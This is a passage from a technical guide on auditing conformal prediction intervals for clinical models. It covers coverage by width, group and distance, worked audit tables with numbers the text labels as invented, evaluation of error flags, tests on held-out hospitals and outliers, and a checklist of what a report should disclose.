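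### Coverage by width, group and distance

The clinic sorts its test patients into fifths by interval width, or by the number of labels in the set, and computes coverage in each. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that a wide spread of set sizes is usually good but doesn't show that the large sets go to the hard cases. If the widest intervals miss most often, the widths don't increase enough for the hard cases. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 61,538 inpatient records from 3,793 US hospitals. Conformal intervals had 95.0% coverage overall, matching the target. Coverage was 96.2% to 99.7% in each of the four fifths of patients with the lowest estimated uncertainty, but 81.7% in the most uncertain fifth. A hybrid method that also used a Bayesian estimate of uncertainty raised coverage in that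 fifth to 90.9%.

Empty prediction sets need to be counted separately. In one test by Hagos and colleagues, overall coverage was 75%, but when the sets were grouped by size, the worst group had 0% coverage because its sets were empty.

The clinic should check coverage separately within known groups, such as age bands, sex, hospital, scanner and diagnosis, and choose these groups before it sees the results. It can also search for groups that nobody thought of. One method, worst-slab coverage, combines the variables into a weighted sum, such as age plus half of body weight, and measures coverage in a "slab" of cases whose sum lies between two values. It repeats this for many combinations and reports the lowest coverage in any slab above a minimum size.

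Such a search always finds an apparent weak spot, because some small groups will have low coverage by chance. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that the search overstates the problem when there are few test cases, and proposes training a classifier to estimate coverage from the input instead. *TabReliBench* searches one half of the test data and measures coverage on the other. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) reports that searching and measuring on the same data can give substantially different values from using separate halves, but prefers the same-data version because it exposes weak spots more readily. That version is useful for suggesting where to look, but checking whether a fault is real requires measuring coverage on the separate half.

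*Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searches for groups that a person can describe, such as "aged 30 or over and a smoker", whose average set size or interval width differs from that of the whole data set. This shows a clinic where its model reports unusual uncertainty, but a group whose intervals have ordinary widths and often miss the true value would not stand out.

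The clinic measures how far each test patient is from, say, the tenth-nearest training patient, sorts the patients by this distance, and divides them into tenths. The choice of distance measure matters less if other measures give a similar pattern across the tenths. Shahbazi and Asudeh got broadly similar maps of untrustworthy regions with six distance measures, but on a data set with only two variables.

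### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a clinic tests its blood pressure model on 4,000 patients. The target coverage is 90%, and every interval is the prediction ± 8 mmHg. All the numbers in this table and the next are invented.

| Distance from the training data | Patients | Outcomes inside the interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest half | 2,000 | 1,890 | 94.5% | 16 mmHg |
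| Next four tenths | 1,600 | 1,470 | 91.9% | 16 mmHg |
| Farthest tenth | 400 | 240 | 60% | 16 mmHg |
| All | 4,000 | 3,600 | 90% | 16 mmHg |

Overall coverage is on target. Coverage in the farthest tenth is 60%, and with 400 patients that figure is accurate to about 5 points either way, so chance can't explain the shortfall. The intervals have the same width in every row, so a doctor who sees only the interval gets no warning.

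The fault is in the score, because the absolute error gives every interval the same width. If the clinic had used a difficulty estimate and still found equal widths, the fault would be that the estimate doesn't rise with distance. Weighting the calibration cases wouldn't help, because the mix of patients hasn't changed.

The clinic can correct this by calibrating the farthest tenth as a separate group or by including distance in the difficulty estimate. If the errors in each group are roughly normal, separate calibration would give about ± 7 mmHg for the nearest nine tenths and ± 16 mmHg for the farthest. The clinic has to compute the new widths from calibration patients and confirm them on a fresh test set, because it chose the remedy after seeing this one. It would still need the outlier test for a patient farther away than anyone in the calibration set.

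### Does the flag find errors?

Good coverage in every row would not show that the flags are useful. To check that, the clinic has to define what counts as an error, which for a label is a wrong answer. For a number, Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, count a prediction as bad if it differs from the outcome by more than a tolerance suited to the task. Ideally, they would flag an input when the probability of a bad prediction for it exceeds a chosen threshold. If that probability is the same for every input, no flag can do better than chance.

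Whether an interval misses the true value is a poor substitute for this definition. If the widths adapted perfectly, intervals of every width would miss 10% of the time. Flagging the patients with the widest intervals would then catch no more misses than flagging patients at random, even though their predictions have the largest errors on average.

With a tolerance of 8 mmHg, the invented clinic has 400 errors among its 4,000 patients. The table shows what happens if it flags the patients farthest from the training data:

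| Patients flagged | Errors among them | Share of all errors flagged | Share of flags that are errors | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | – | 10% |
| 200 (5%) | 100 | 25% | 50% | 7.9% |
| 400 (10%) | 160 | 40% | 40% | 6.7% |
| 800 (20%) | 200 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |

Distance is a useful signal because it does better than flagging 10% of patients at random, which would catch about 10% of the errors and leave the error rate among the rest unchanged. But most of the benefit comes from the first 400 flags. The next 400 catch only 40 errors, no better than random flags, and half of all errors remain unflagged because they occur in familiar patients.

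The clinic can choose the flag rate by weighing missed errors against unnecessary reviews. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes Chow's rule, which assigns a fixed penalty to each withheld prediction. If a missed error is as bad as four unnecessary reviews, and a review always catches the error, flagging more patients is worthwhile as long as more than about one in four of the additional flags is an error. That holds for the first 200 patients, where 50% of flags are errors, and the next 200 (30%), but not for the 400 after them (10%). In this literature, "coverage" means the share of cases the system doesn't withhold, not the share of intervals that contain the outcome.

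### Finding atypical cases with known outcomes

The tenth of a routine test set that is farthest from the training data may still not be very far from it. A clinic that wants to know how the warning performs on patients very unlike those in the training data has to add such patients to the test set.

The clinic can test the warning on whole groups left out of training and calibration, such as another hospital or later years. In chemistry, the group can be every compound with a particular core structure, because a random split would put near-identical compounds in both the training and test data.

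*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 80% to 98% on test patients from the original data set, but below 25% for every model on patients from another database. Because there were only two labels, each model gave over three quarters of those patients either a single wrong label or an empty set.

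*Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested models that predict death from sepsis using gene activity, holding out each of four patient cohorts in turn. A logistic regression on groups of related genes averaged 91.0% coverage against a 90% target. Models using individual genes fell well short of the target, although they were competitive at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived. Good accuracy at a new hospital therefore does not show that coverage is good there. Calibrating on the held-out cohort's own outcomes brought coverage close to the target, which indicates that the shortfall came from the calibration data.

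This design shows how a system copes with the kinds of difference between the available hospitals. Four hospitals provide only four observations of those differences, however many patients they have. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) uses separate hospitals for fitting the model, choosing patient groups, setting thresholds and testing. It notes that repetitions with the hospitals reassigned are not independent, because they reuse the same hospitals. A held-out hospital may also treat mostly ordinary patients, so the clinic should still sort that hospital's patients by distance.

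Holding out a time period has similar limits, and coverage must be measured on the later period. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) trained models on people who enrolled in 2004–05, 50.6% of whom developed the disease, and tested them on people who enrolled in 2010–21, 17.8% of whom did. The models still ranked people well by risk. But the study assessed its prediction sets over 500 splits designed to keep calibration and test cases exchangeable, so those results can't show whether sets calibrated on the early group would keep their coverage in the later one.

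**Remove outliers and return them for the test.** Shahbazi and Asudeh drew 30 samples of 10,000 house sales, removed the outliers from each, split the rest into training and test data, and added the outliers to the test data. Because the sale prices are known, the clinic can use this design to measure both coverage and flag quality on atypical cases. Three cautions apply:

- If the clinic picks the outliers by the same distance that triggers its flag, the flag will find them by construction. It should pick them another way.
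- Outliers are overrepresented in the test data, so overall coverage there is not the coverage that patients would get.
- The removed cases are only as strange as the strangest cases on record.

The last limit doesn't apply when someone can measure the outcome at any input. For a model of road altitude in northern Denmark, Shahbazi and Asudeh chose 6,400 locations at random across the whole area, including parts with few roads, and got the true altitudes from a public service. Laboratory experiments and simulations sometimes make such checks possible too, but a clinic can't measure a drug's effect on a 17-year-old if it has no patient of that age.

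A clinic should test the warning on several kinds of foreign input, including plausible mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point. Hagos and colleagues trained three networks to sort images of cervical cells into four categories, then tested them at a 95% coverage target on the original test images with increasing random noise and on images of bone marrow. The prediction sets grew with noise for only one network, and grew on the bone marrow images for only a different one. A clinic that ran just one of these tests would have approved a network that failed the other.

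The bone marrow test measures how often the warning appears, not coverage. It also can't show what happens when an input is only slightly unusual.

### What to disclose

A report on such a system should give a reader enough to repeat these counts:

- The coverage target, the nonconformity score, and the number, source and dates of the calibration cases. If several cases come from one patient or slide, the number of patients or slides too.
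- Coverage overall and by width or set size, known group and distance, with the number of cases behind every percentage. Groups too small to judge should appear as "unknown" rather than drop out of the table.
- The spread of widths or set sizes, with the number of empty sets and infinite intervals.
- The definition of an error, the rule for raising a flag, the share of cases flagged, the share of errors among them, and the error rate among the rest.
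- How the developers obtained atypical test cases, and which kinds of input they never tested, such as patients under 40.
- Which groups and thresholds they fixed in advance, which they chose after seeing the results, and whether fresh data confirmed the latter.
- The changes that would require a new audit, such as a new scanner, a retrained model or an adolescent service.
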